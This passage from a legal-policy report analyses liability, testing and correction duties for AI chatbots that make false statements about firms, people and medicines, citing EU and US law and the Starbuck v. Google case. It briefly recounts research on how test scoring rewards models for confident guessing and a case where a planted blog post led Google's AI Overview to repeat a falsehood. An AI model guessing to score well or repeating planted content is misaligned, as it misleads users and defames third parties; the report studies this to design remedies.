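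False statements about people may also be treated differently in China. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, proposes presuming fault if the infringer is a personal information processor, and applying ordinary fault liability in other cases. The presumption could help a sole trader whom a chatbot accused of forgery, but not a company like Tervane.

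### What reduces false statements, and what it costs

To judge whether a developer did enough, a court must know what it could have done. One option is retrieval, which helps most when a reliable source exists. The pharmacy's chatbot, for example, could look up the two drugs in an interaction database before answering the warfarin question. The search adds some delay and expense to each answer, and the developer must choose and maintain the sources. The model can also misread or embellish what it finds. In the Munich case, none of the pages that the overviews linked to contained the accusations.

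Checking claims is meant to close that gap. A second program splits the draft answer into separate claims, compares each with the sources and removes those that have no support. OpenAI objected in a 2024 memorandum that any attempt to mediate output in real time would undercut the core benefits of a language model, which include producing new text in seconds. This is a fair objection to checking everything, since some output, such as a limerick, needs no sources.

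A developer can check replies selectively. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day and each check costs 0.2 cents. Checking every reply would cost €2,000 a day, but if only 2% make a serious claim about a named person or firm, checking those would cost €40. These prices are invented, but the ratio shows why a court should ask which replies the developer means before accepting that checking is too expensive.

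A checker can also remove true statements, and this loss is harder to see. Suppose that, in 1,000 test questions about small firms, the chatbot makes 12 false accusations and 40 true ones. A checker removes 9 of the false ones, but also 4 of the true ones because it cannot find the source. Four homeowners are then not told about a builder who cheated his customers. For accusations of crime, the checker still seems worthwhile, because a false accusation can ruin a small firm and the homeowner can look for references elsewhere. If it removed 30 of the 40 true accusations, the developer would have a good reason for leaving it out.

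### Why models guess

The third measure is to train the model to say when it does not know. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual methods reward guessing instead.

Part of their argument concerns a model's basic training, in which it learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, or a small firm's court record from other firms' records. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after basic training is at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate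 how many the model has never seen.

The result applies only to models that answer even when they don't know, so it does not by itself excuse developers. Kalai and colleagues do not consider hallucinations inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. They think hallucinations persist largely because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who train for high scores train their models to guess.

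The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 from answering. This is above zero only if *p* exceeds 75%, so below that threshold declining gives a higher expected score.

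OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper, using short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no deduction | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The usual scoring puts the older model slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model's share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. The comparison understates how many correct answers are lost through caution, because the models differ in other ways and the questions were deliberately hard. On easier questions, a cautious model would more often decline to answer when it would have been right. Both models are well over a year old, but the choice between scoring rules is the same for their successors.

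A court can therefore treat the scoring rule as evidence. A developer that says it did everything possible to prevent invented accusations can explain how it scored its model on questions about obscure firms, and whether the model ever scored higher for declining to answer than for guessing. Commercial pressure makes it difficult to reward declining, because a model that often declines looks worse in public rankings and may annoy customers. That pressure is also a good reason not to let industry custom determine whether a developer did enough.

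### Presuming care after compliance

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created a presumption in the developer's favour. It required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by those systems. If a developer met the law's documentation duties and the attorney general's rules, a court had to presume that the developer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's enforcement actions, and it did not concern false statements.

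This approach is appealing because a company knows in advance what to do, and a small one can follow a list without employing experts to debate what reasonable care means. However, the list included items that a careless developer could easily write, such as a general statement of foreseeable and harmful uses. If the same model applied to false statements, a developer could complete the required documents and Tervane would need its test files to show that they were weak evidence of reasonable care, so the presumption would restore the problem that the reform was supposed to solve.

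No court ever applied Colorado's presumption. A federal court blocked enforcement of the original act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before the original took effect. The new law drops annual impact assessments and the duty of care to which the presumption was attached, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead give deployers information on a system's uses and known limitations, and keep records for three years.

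Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An applicant who is denied a job because of a false report of theft can ask to have wrong personal data corrected and for a human review. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, notes that the law creates no new right to sue, and that until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

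Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not cover most chatbots. It exempts technology that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions the bill regulates and a usage policy prohibits that use. The second condition is nearly a formality, although the first limits how much this weakens the law.

Compliance will remain relevant even without a formal presumption. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will use governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. A court should weigh compliance with a standard in proportion to what the standard requires on the error at issue. Meeting a standard that sets a maximum rate of dangerous answers about common medicines, as measured by an outsider, would be strong evidence for the pharmacy's developer,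 whereas a certificate that the developer has a risk policy would not be.

### Proving that no better design existed

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill called the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, a critical commentary by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, the bill would require a developer whose system causes harm to prove that it adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. On that reading, the bill would reverse the rule in many American states, where the claimant must prove that a safer design was available.

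This test is harder to satisfy with paperwork than Colorado's, because the developer has to compare its system with an alternative, which produces results that an expert can reproduce. It also suits false statements, since the alternative is often the same chatbot with a database lookup or a checker added.

Its weakness is that "none existed" is nearly impossible to prove, because somebody can always imagine a better model. Public Knowledge worries most about people who release models for anyone to download, since they cannot control later uses and may lack the money to defend a lawsuit. It also notes that deployers would be liable only for intentional misuse or for substantial modifications that the developer had not authorised or anticipated. The pharmacy that told its chatbot to keep answers short and reassuring might therefore avoid liability, leaving the developer liable for the pharmacy's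 instruction.

A narrower version would avoid much of this. The claimant would name one precaution that was on the market when the developer released the system, and the developer would then have to show why it did not use that precaution. Tervane could name a source check for criminal accusations without seeing the files. The developer could answer with its own tests showing, for instance, that the check also removed most true warnings.

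A rebuttal clause to accompany the presumption of fault could then read:

> The developer rebuts the presumption of fault if it proves that, before the system made the statement, the developer:
> (a) had tested the system for false statements of that kind;
> (b) had adopted the reasonably available measures known to reduce them substantially, or had good reason not to; and
> (c) had acted within a reasonable time on any complaint about the same falsehood.
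> A general warning, a certificate or compliance with industry practice is evidence of care but does not rebut the presumption by itself.

The developer could separately rebut the presumption of causation by showing that the measures it neglected would have prevented only a small share of such errors.

The clause requires more of OpenAI than the Georgia court did, and more of the Chinese provider than the Hangzhou court appears to have required, judging by accounts of its decision. But it doesn't require a developer to prevent every false statement. Suppose the developer tested its chatbot on small firms, added a checker that reduced invented accusations from 12 to 3 in 1,000 questions, and had received no complaint from Tervane. Suppose also that the accusation of forgery was one the checker missed. The developer should win, and Tervane would have to bear the loss of the contract.

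## Assessing the risk of false statements before deployment

The fault clause proposed earlier counts against a developer that cannot produce an "adequate" impact assessment, so a court has to know what an adequate one contains. A developer could reasonably proceed in this order:

1. Define what people will use the system for and whom its answers may affect.
2. List the kinds of false statement that could harm those people.
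3. Test how often the system makes each kind.
4. Decide what rate is tolerable, preferably before seeing the results.
5. Choose safeguards for the kinds that exceed that rate, and test again.
6. Record the decision and who made it.
7. Have somebody outside the team review it.

### Uses, affected people and kinds of falsehood

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list every use, but it can read the logs of its previous model. It will find that people ask about builders, medicines and tenancy disputes, whether or not it marketed the chatbot for those uses. But if the developer considers only its users, it will test whether the homeowner gets useful answers and overlook Tervane.

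| False statement | Who may be harmed | What to ask | Who can judge the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented crime or misconduct | the person or firm named | whether named firms are reliable, including leading questions | somebody with access to court registers |
| Wrong advice on medicines | the patient | common drug combinations, in many wordings | a pharmacist |
| Wrong legal rule or deadline | the user | how long a tenant has to contest an eviction | a lawyer from that country |
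| Invented source or quotation | the reader and the supposed author | requests for references | anyone who can look up the source |

If the system searches the web, the developer should also test it with planted falsehoods. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, the journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. A day later, Google's AI Overview listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. A competitor of Tervane could just as easily publish a page about forged certificates.

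### What to count and who judges it

One reply can contain many claims. If the chatbot correctly gives Tervane's address, telephone number and eight of its services but adds the invented fine, only one of the eleven claims (about 9%) is false, yet the homeowner still hires somebody else. For liability, the most useful figure is the share of replies with at least one harmful false statement. Engineers looking for the cause of an error may prefer to count individual claims. An assessment should give both figures, because otherwise the developer can choose the one that looks better. It should separately report how often the system declined to answer.

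Experts are expensive, so developers often have another AI model judge the replies. This is acceptable if people check a sample of its verdicts, including replies that it passed. Suppose the judging model flags 30 of 1,000 replies as false, and people confirm 24 of them. They also check 200 of the 970 replies that it passed and find two false ones, which suggests about ten in all 970. The best estimate is then 34 false replies in total, but it is rough because it relies on only two missed errors.

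### What a clean test proves

A developer may find no errors in testing and still release a system that makes thousands of false statements. Suppose the developer tests the system on 3,000 questions, drawn at random from those that users ask, and every answer is correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At 10 million answers a day, that rate would mean 10,000 false answers daily, and although the actual number may be much lower, this test cannot establish that.

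If no test produces an error, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To bring the limit down to 100 false answers a day, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without an error. A single error in the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or nearly 16,000 false answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Asking 300 questions in ten wordings each reveals less than asking 3,000 different questions, because a model that answers one wording of a question correctly will usually answer most of the others correctly too. The developer should still repeat some questions word for word, since Google's system can answer a query correctly and then answer the same query wrongly a few seconds later.

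A random sample also tends to miss errors on rare subjects. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about a small firm, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. A test of 3,000 random questions would include only about three on small firms and would have a 74% chance of finding none of these errors. Yet if the chatbot gave 10 million answers a day, 1,000 of them would be false statements about small firms. A separate sample of 1,000 questions about such firms would turn up about 100 errors.

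Another reason to sample private individuals separately is that public test sets cover facts anyone can look up, and no reference book records that a particular plumber has never been in trouble with the law. The developer could recruit volunteers who agree to let the chatbot answer questions about them and then check the replies. It could also ask the chatbot about invented people, since almost any specific biography it gives them will be false. This is cheaper, but a model may treat an invented name differently from a real one that appeared once or twice in its training data.

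### How often Google's AI Overviews are wrong

The widely reported figure of 91% accuracy for Google's AI Overviews comes from a test that Oumi, an AI company, ran at the request of The New York Times. According to *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, into Google's search box. It saved each overview and the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the answer with the known correct one, and one of Oumi's own models checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

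| Result with Google's Gemini 3 model, early 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 91% of 1,609 |
| Correct answer, and the sources support every claim | 39% of 1,609 |
| Correct answer, but with at least one unsupported claim | 52% of 1,609 |
| Claims that the sources support | 67% of 4,876 |

The same test gives a failure rate of 9%, 33% or 61%, depending on what counts as a failure. The two higher figures do not measure falsehood, because a claim may be true even if the cited page does not contain it. But the 9% may be too low for a court's purposes, because it covers only the answer to the question. Oumi did not check whether the additional claims in each overview were true, and these could easily include an accusation against a third party.

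Oumi could compare Gemini 3 with the older Gemini 2 on only 158 questions. Gemini 3 answered 94% correctly, up from 89% for Gemini 2, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. In Webb's breakdown, 37% of all 158 overviews were correct but ungrounded with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, which is about 42% and 60% of the correct answers. The newspaper article reports the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers.

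Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points, which answers the objection about mistakes. The objection about realistic searches is stronger. The newspaper article says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, a figure one can reach by applying the 9% to its five trillion searches a year. That calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's. For Tervane, however, a test on obscure facts is more informative than one on popular searches.

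Caution is also warranted because Oumi sells tools for detecting hallucinations and reports checking its judging model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Still, Google's own test found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company says that AI Overviews do better because they search first. An assessor should therefore test the finished product, since the model alone may perform differently. But search does not prevent every error. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an overview linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

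### From a rate to a decision

Whether a rate of false answers is tolerable depends on how many people receive them and how much harm they cause. Suppose customers ask the pharmacy's chatbot 20 questions a day about taking a painkiller with a blood thinner, and 0.4% of the answers are dangerous, or about 29 a year. If half of the customers who receive those answers take ibuprofen for a week, and this causes two extra bleeds per 1,000 people, the pharmacy can expect one extra bleed in about 34 years. The pharmacy might well decide that this is tolerable, but a developer that supplies 500 such pharmacies can expect about 15 extra bleeds a year, and checking a drug database would cost it little by comparison. The developer should therefore do its own assessment, even if each pharmacy also does one.

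The developer should set the tolerable rate of false statements before testing. Otherwise, after finding 12 invented accusations in 1,000 replies, it may be tempted to decide that 15 would have been acceptable. If the rate is too high, the developer can add a safeguard such as a source check. It must then test again with new questions, since engineers may have fixed only the errors they had seen. The second test should also measure how many true answers the safeguard removed.

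The record should identify the exact version of the system, include the questions, the replies, the tolerable rate of false statements and the reasons for that rate, and name the person who approved the release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers of the most advanced models should divide such work under a voluntary EU code. The four roles are owning each risk, providing support and monitoring, overseeing the process, and giving assurance that it works. A small company can't employ four people for this, but it can at least stop the manager responsible for the launch date from approving the risk alone.

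Outside reviewers should be able to test the system with new questions. With only the developer's report, they can check the calculations but cannot tell whether the developer left out subjects on which the system did poorly.

### What EU law requires before release

Article 9 of the AI Act closely resembles these steps. The developer of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it has set beforehand. But the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding on loans, so Article 9 does not cover the chatbot that maligned Tervane. It covers the pharmacy's chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

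Even for high-risk systems, the duty does not apply yet. The European Union's 2026 omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Article 9 when it took effect on 27 July, six days before the article was due to apply. The European Union explained in the recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Commission may limit Article 9 for some of those products where the law for their sector already gives equivalent protection.

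The omnibus also clarified a generous transitional rule. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software released in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without an assessment under Article 9.

Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights assessment from certain deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that assess customers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template and will accept comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers must complete the assessment before they use the system, and they must send the results to a regulator. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027. Under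 the omnibus, a deployer can refer to its data-protection assessment instead of repeating material from it.

The separate rules for general-purpose models leave much of this assessment to the developer. Article 53 requires developers to document their tests but largely lets them choose which tests to run. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must also assess "systemic" risks. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer could treat mass-produced defamation as a threat to fundamental rights, but nothing on this list requires it to test for invented accusations against, for example, a boiler installer. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties, although, according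 to the omnibus recitals, following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) may turn out to be more useful. Article 34 requires very large search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to public health and fundamental rights. Google Search already has this duty. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026), and its obligations start in January 2027.

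The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, and it is unclear whether it also covers replies made without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. This seems right, because users can hardly tell which function produced an answer. But a developer could still conclude that invented accusations against small firms are too scattered to be a systemic risk.

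### Data protection and the American guidance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and it requires a company to carry out an assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. A careful assessment of a chatbot should therefore cover false statements about individuals, such as Tervane's owner, but it need not cover statements about Tervane as a company or about warfarin.

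In its 2024 profile on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation", its word for confident false output, as one of twelve risks. NIST advises developers to verify the sources that a system cites and warns them against judging its performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. This advice applies to ordinary chatbots and is voluntary, but a court could still ask why a developer ignored it.

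| Rule | Who assesses | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot's false statements? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | developers of high-risk systems | no, unless the chatbot has a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 27 | certain deployers of high-risk systems | no, with the same exception |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | developers of general-purpose models | only if the developer chooses to test for them or treats them as a systemic risk |
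| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | very large platforms and search engines | partly, where they amount to a systemic risk |
| General Data Protection Regulation | whoever decides how to process personal data | partly, if they concern individuals |
| NIST profile | anyone who chooses to use it | yes, but it is not binding |

None of the binding rules requires the developer of an ordinary chatbot to measure how often it produces made-up accusations against small firms. A statute that relies on impact assessments would have to create this duty itself.

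### Whether compulsory assessments change conduct

New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring software since July 2023. Employers must pay an independent auditor, publish the report and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

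The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the software largely determines the decision or counts for more than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for when an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that ignores the law.

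The published reports also looked suspiciously good. US employment lawyers become concerned when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 80%, although auditors said in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had removed a report with two poor results from its website before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the software.

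Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, that the state auditors found at least 17, and that the city received only two complaints in two years. The low number of complaints is unsurprising because applicants cannot see what the software did.

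The law did change some conduct, since one employer told the researchers it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. But they could not determine whether discrimination had fallen, and they studied only the law's first months and employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that companies can easily avoid an assessment duty when they decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks.

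Large platforms cannot avoid the Digital Services Act this way, because the Commission designates them. The evidence on the Act's effect is mixed. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the platforms' first two rounds of risk reports on elections and public debate, including those for Google Search, and finds no substantive change. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes an official report that calls the platforms' risk management generally effective, but that report relied on data the platforms had supplied. Neither finding shows what the platforms would have done without the duty.

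Whether a chatbot must be assessed for the risk of false statements should depend on facts that outsiders can verify, such as the number of users or whether it answers questions about medicines. The duty should fall on the developer as well as the deployer. New York placed its duty to audit hiring software on employers, but most of them rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine how it works. A pharmacy that rents a chatbot would have the same problem.

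### When a candid assessment becomes evidence

New York's experience suggests that developers have good reason to fear that a candid assessment will help the people who sue them. The maximum penalty for ignoring New York's audit law is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. *Null Compliance* points out that a company's lawyers may therefore advise it to break the law rather than publish evidence against itself.

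One answer is to keep assessments out of court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for much of what hospitals report to specialist safety organisations, so that staff will discuss mistakes openly. Injured patients can still use their medical records. But Tervane has no comparable record, and if the assessment were secret, the court could not tell whether the developer had done one properly. A weaker protection lets regulators read the assessment but restricts how they may use it. For search engines and platforms that use AI, the omnibus recitals let authorities use information obtained under one EU law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This may encourage companies to be candid with regulators, but it does not help claimants.

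It seems better to let the court see the assessment but limit what it may conclude from it:

> A court shall not infer fault merely because an assessment records false statements that the developer found in testing. It may infer fault if the developer released the system without reducing their rate to the limit it had set, or set a limit that no careful developer would have accepted.

Under this clause, a developer that found 12 invented accusations in 1,000 replies and reduced them to three could produce its records without fear that the original 12 would decide the case. A developer that found 12 and did nothing would rightly be in a weaker position. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024) similarly expect a developer's ability to contest a claim to depend on good practice in design and maintenance, in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*.

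The presumption of fault is also a better deterrent than New York's fine, because it applies in every lawsuit. A developer with no assessment would face the presumption in a suit by each firm that its chatbot defamed, so the cost of not testing would grow with the harm. This works only if the firms find out about the false statements, and many never will. A regulator should therefore also prescribe which kinds of false statement developers must test for and the minimum sample for each, and should test the system with some new questions of its own. A developer could then no longer protect itself by leaving out the test on small firms, because anyone reading the assessment could see the breach.

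## Monitoring, correcting and updating after release

A developer can test its chatbot carefully before release and still learn months later that it accuses Tervane Heating of forgery, or that its answer about two medicines, once safe, has become dangerous. Courts had already faced this problem with physical products and made manufacturers responsible for what they learn, or should learn, after sale.

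### Where the duty comes from

German manufacturers must monitor their products in use. The Federal Court of Justice derived this duty from general negligence law, without a special statute. In 1981 it considered fungicides that no longer protected apple trees because the fungus had become resistant. It held that a manufacturer must follow complaints and scientific research, and may have to warn customers if its product stops working. A chatbot's answer about two drugs can similarly go out of date.

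In a 1986 case about a motorcyclist who died after fitting a fairing made by another company, the court extended the duty to dangers from accessories. By analogy, a developer should find out how pharmacies typically set up its model. In 2008, the court limited the duty, holding that the maker of unsafe nursing beds did not have to pay for refitting them. A warning can be enough if it lets owners avoid the danger. That limit suits a chatbot poorly, because Tervane can't act on a warning and the developer can change the system, which it runs itself.

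These cases concerned bodily injury and damaged property. Tervane would have to persuade a court to extend the same duty to reputational harm, although the 2013 autocomplete ruling already required Google to act once it had notice.

American courts often consult the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law. It asks whether a reasonable seller would warn people after the sale, which depends on whether:

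- the seller knows, or should know, that the product creates a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
- the warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

A chatbot developer can often find the accounts that received a false reply, whereas a toaster manufacturer may not know who owns its toasters. Correcting the chatbot only for future users would not reach the homeowner, but the developer could also message him to say that the accusation against Tervane was wrong. If the message arrives before he signs with the competitor, Tervane may keep the contract.

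*Law Proofing the Future* argues that the general law can usually deal with new technology and that early, specialised rules tend to become outdated. Post-sale duties are good evidence for the first point, since judges developed them in cases about products such as brakes and fungicides and can apply them to software. But these duties do not specify how many days a developer has to answer a complaint, and a small firm cannot easily wait for a court to decide.

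### What EU law requires after release

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | it supplies a high-risk system | collect and analyse data on how the system performs | throughout the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 20 | it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements | correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers | immediately |
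| AI Act, Article 73 | a high-risk system causes a serious incident | report to the national authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, and 2 for some large-scale incidents |
| General Data Protection Regulation | it holds inaccurate personal data | correct or erase the data, and tell recipients where feasible | one month to respond, or three in complex cases |
| Product Liability Directive | a missing or faulty update within its control injures somebody | compensate the victim | does not set one for updates |

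The AI Act's duties have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and even then they will not cover the chatbot that accused Tervane. If hiring software falsely reported that someone had committed theft, that could be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already track and report serious incidents under Article 55, but a single accusation against a boiler firm is unlikely to be one.

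Article 73 also bars the developer, before it informs the authority, from investigating in a way that alters the system and could hinder a later search for the cause. This need not delay a correction, because the developer can save a copy of the faulty version and then change the one that people use.

Under Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive, the defence that a defect arose after release is unavailable if the defect came from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. According to its recitals, the Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates.

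Suppose the pharmacy launches its chatbot in January 2027, regulators publish a new drug interaction in March, and in June the chatbot gives a patient the same answer it gave in January. The companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the answer was correct in January. Under Article 7, the court must also consider the safety that people could expect when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a chatbot that the developer still runs remains under that control. A manufacturer is not liable if the owner fails to install an update, but this exception hardly matters for a website, where an update reaches every user at once.

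### Starbuck v. Google

An American case shows how complaints can strengthen a claim. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X on 13 December, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again on 22 February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini.

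Starbuck sent Google two more complaints, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which its legal department received. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. They contained claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not contend that any of this was true. PPC Land reports that Starbuck wants $15 million, and that a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had addressed in 2023, which cannot fully answer a claim about outputs from 2025.

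On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck did not attach the two letters from 2025 or say which statements they identified. Adams replied that the letters might have listed the same 22 claims, and that the people responsible might have read them and done nothing. Google also argued that its lawyers did not control its AI. Adams would not assume this before seeing evidence, because running such a system is a team effort.

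The ruling is limited because a Delaware court at this stage accepts the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could succeed, not whether it probably will. For the same reason, Adams did not yet decide the effect of Google's warnings, which will be considered later, when there is evidence of who saw them. The Georgia court in *Walters* had such evidence, and Walters had never asked for a correction. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually meet the same stricter standard of fault as Walters.

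Some of his evidence is weak. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but the figure comes from Google's AI. The AI also generated false criminal convictions, so this number could be false too. Google's logs would be a much better source.

The dates also show why a "reasonable time" needs to be defined in days. If Google had seven days from the first letter, all 22 outputs came after the deadline. If it had 30 days, only five did.

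The fault clause proposed earlier has a weakness here, since it refers to a complaint about "the same falsehood". If Starbuck's letters mentioned an invented assault, Google could say that it had no notice of the invented shooting. Point (c) should therefore read:

> (c) did not act within a reasonable time on a complaint with evidence that the system had made the same kind of false accusation against the same person or firm.

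A complaint about either an invented assault or an invented shooting would put the developer on notice of both, because both are accusations of violent crime. A complaint about a wrong birthday would not put the developer on notice of either accusation.

### From complaint to correction

A developer should not rely only on complaints, because most firms never learn what a chatbot said about them. It can take a regular sample of replies that accuse a named person or firm of something serious, and check whether they have a source. Once a complaint arrives, no EU or American law sets a timetable for each step. For a serious accusation, these limits seem reasonable:

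| Step | Time after the complaint | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt and preserve the logs | 1 day | the complaint and its date |
| Try to reproduce the statement, and block it provisionally if it has no source | 3 days | questions, replies and model version |
| Decide whether it is false | 14 days | the evidence and the reasons |
| Correct it and test other wordings | 30 days | results before and after |
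| Test later versions | before each release | results for each version |

Three days is too long to leave a dangerous medical answer in place. The pharmacy can switch off replies about drug combinations within hours and send customers who ask about them to a pharmacist.

The complaint form must accept people who have never used the chatbot. Tervane has no account and may have only the homeowner's recollection of the reply. If the chatbot makes the accusation in 5% of its replies, a developer that tries to reproduce it 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 60 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. The developer should also search its logs for Tervane's name before reporting that it found nothing.

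To decide whether a statement is false, the developer needs evidence other than the chatbot's own answer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a research project. When the investigators asked it to confirm this, it did. Tervane can send a court extract, and the developer can look for the newspaper article that the chatbot quoted. If the developer finds no source for a serious accusation, it should treat the accusation as false without requiring Tervane to prove that it never forged anything.

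To test the correction, the developer should ask about Tervane with its name misspelled, in other languages, and indirectly, for example by asking which local installers to avoid. If 300 varied questions produce no accusation, the true rate is probably below 1%. The developer should also check that the chatbot still gives correct facts about the firm and about others with similar names.

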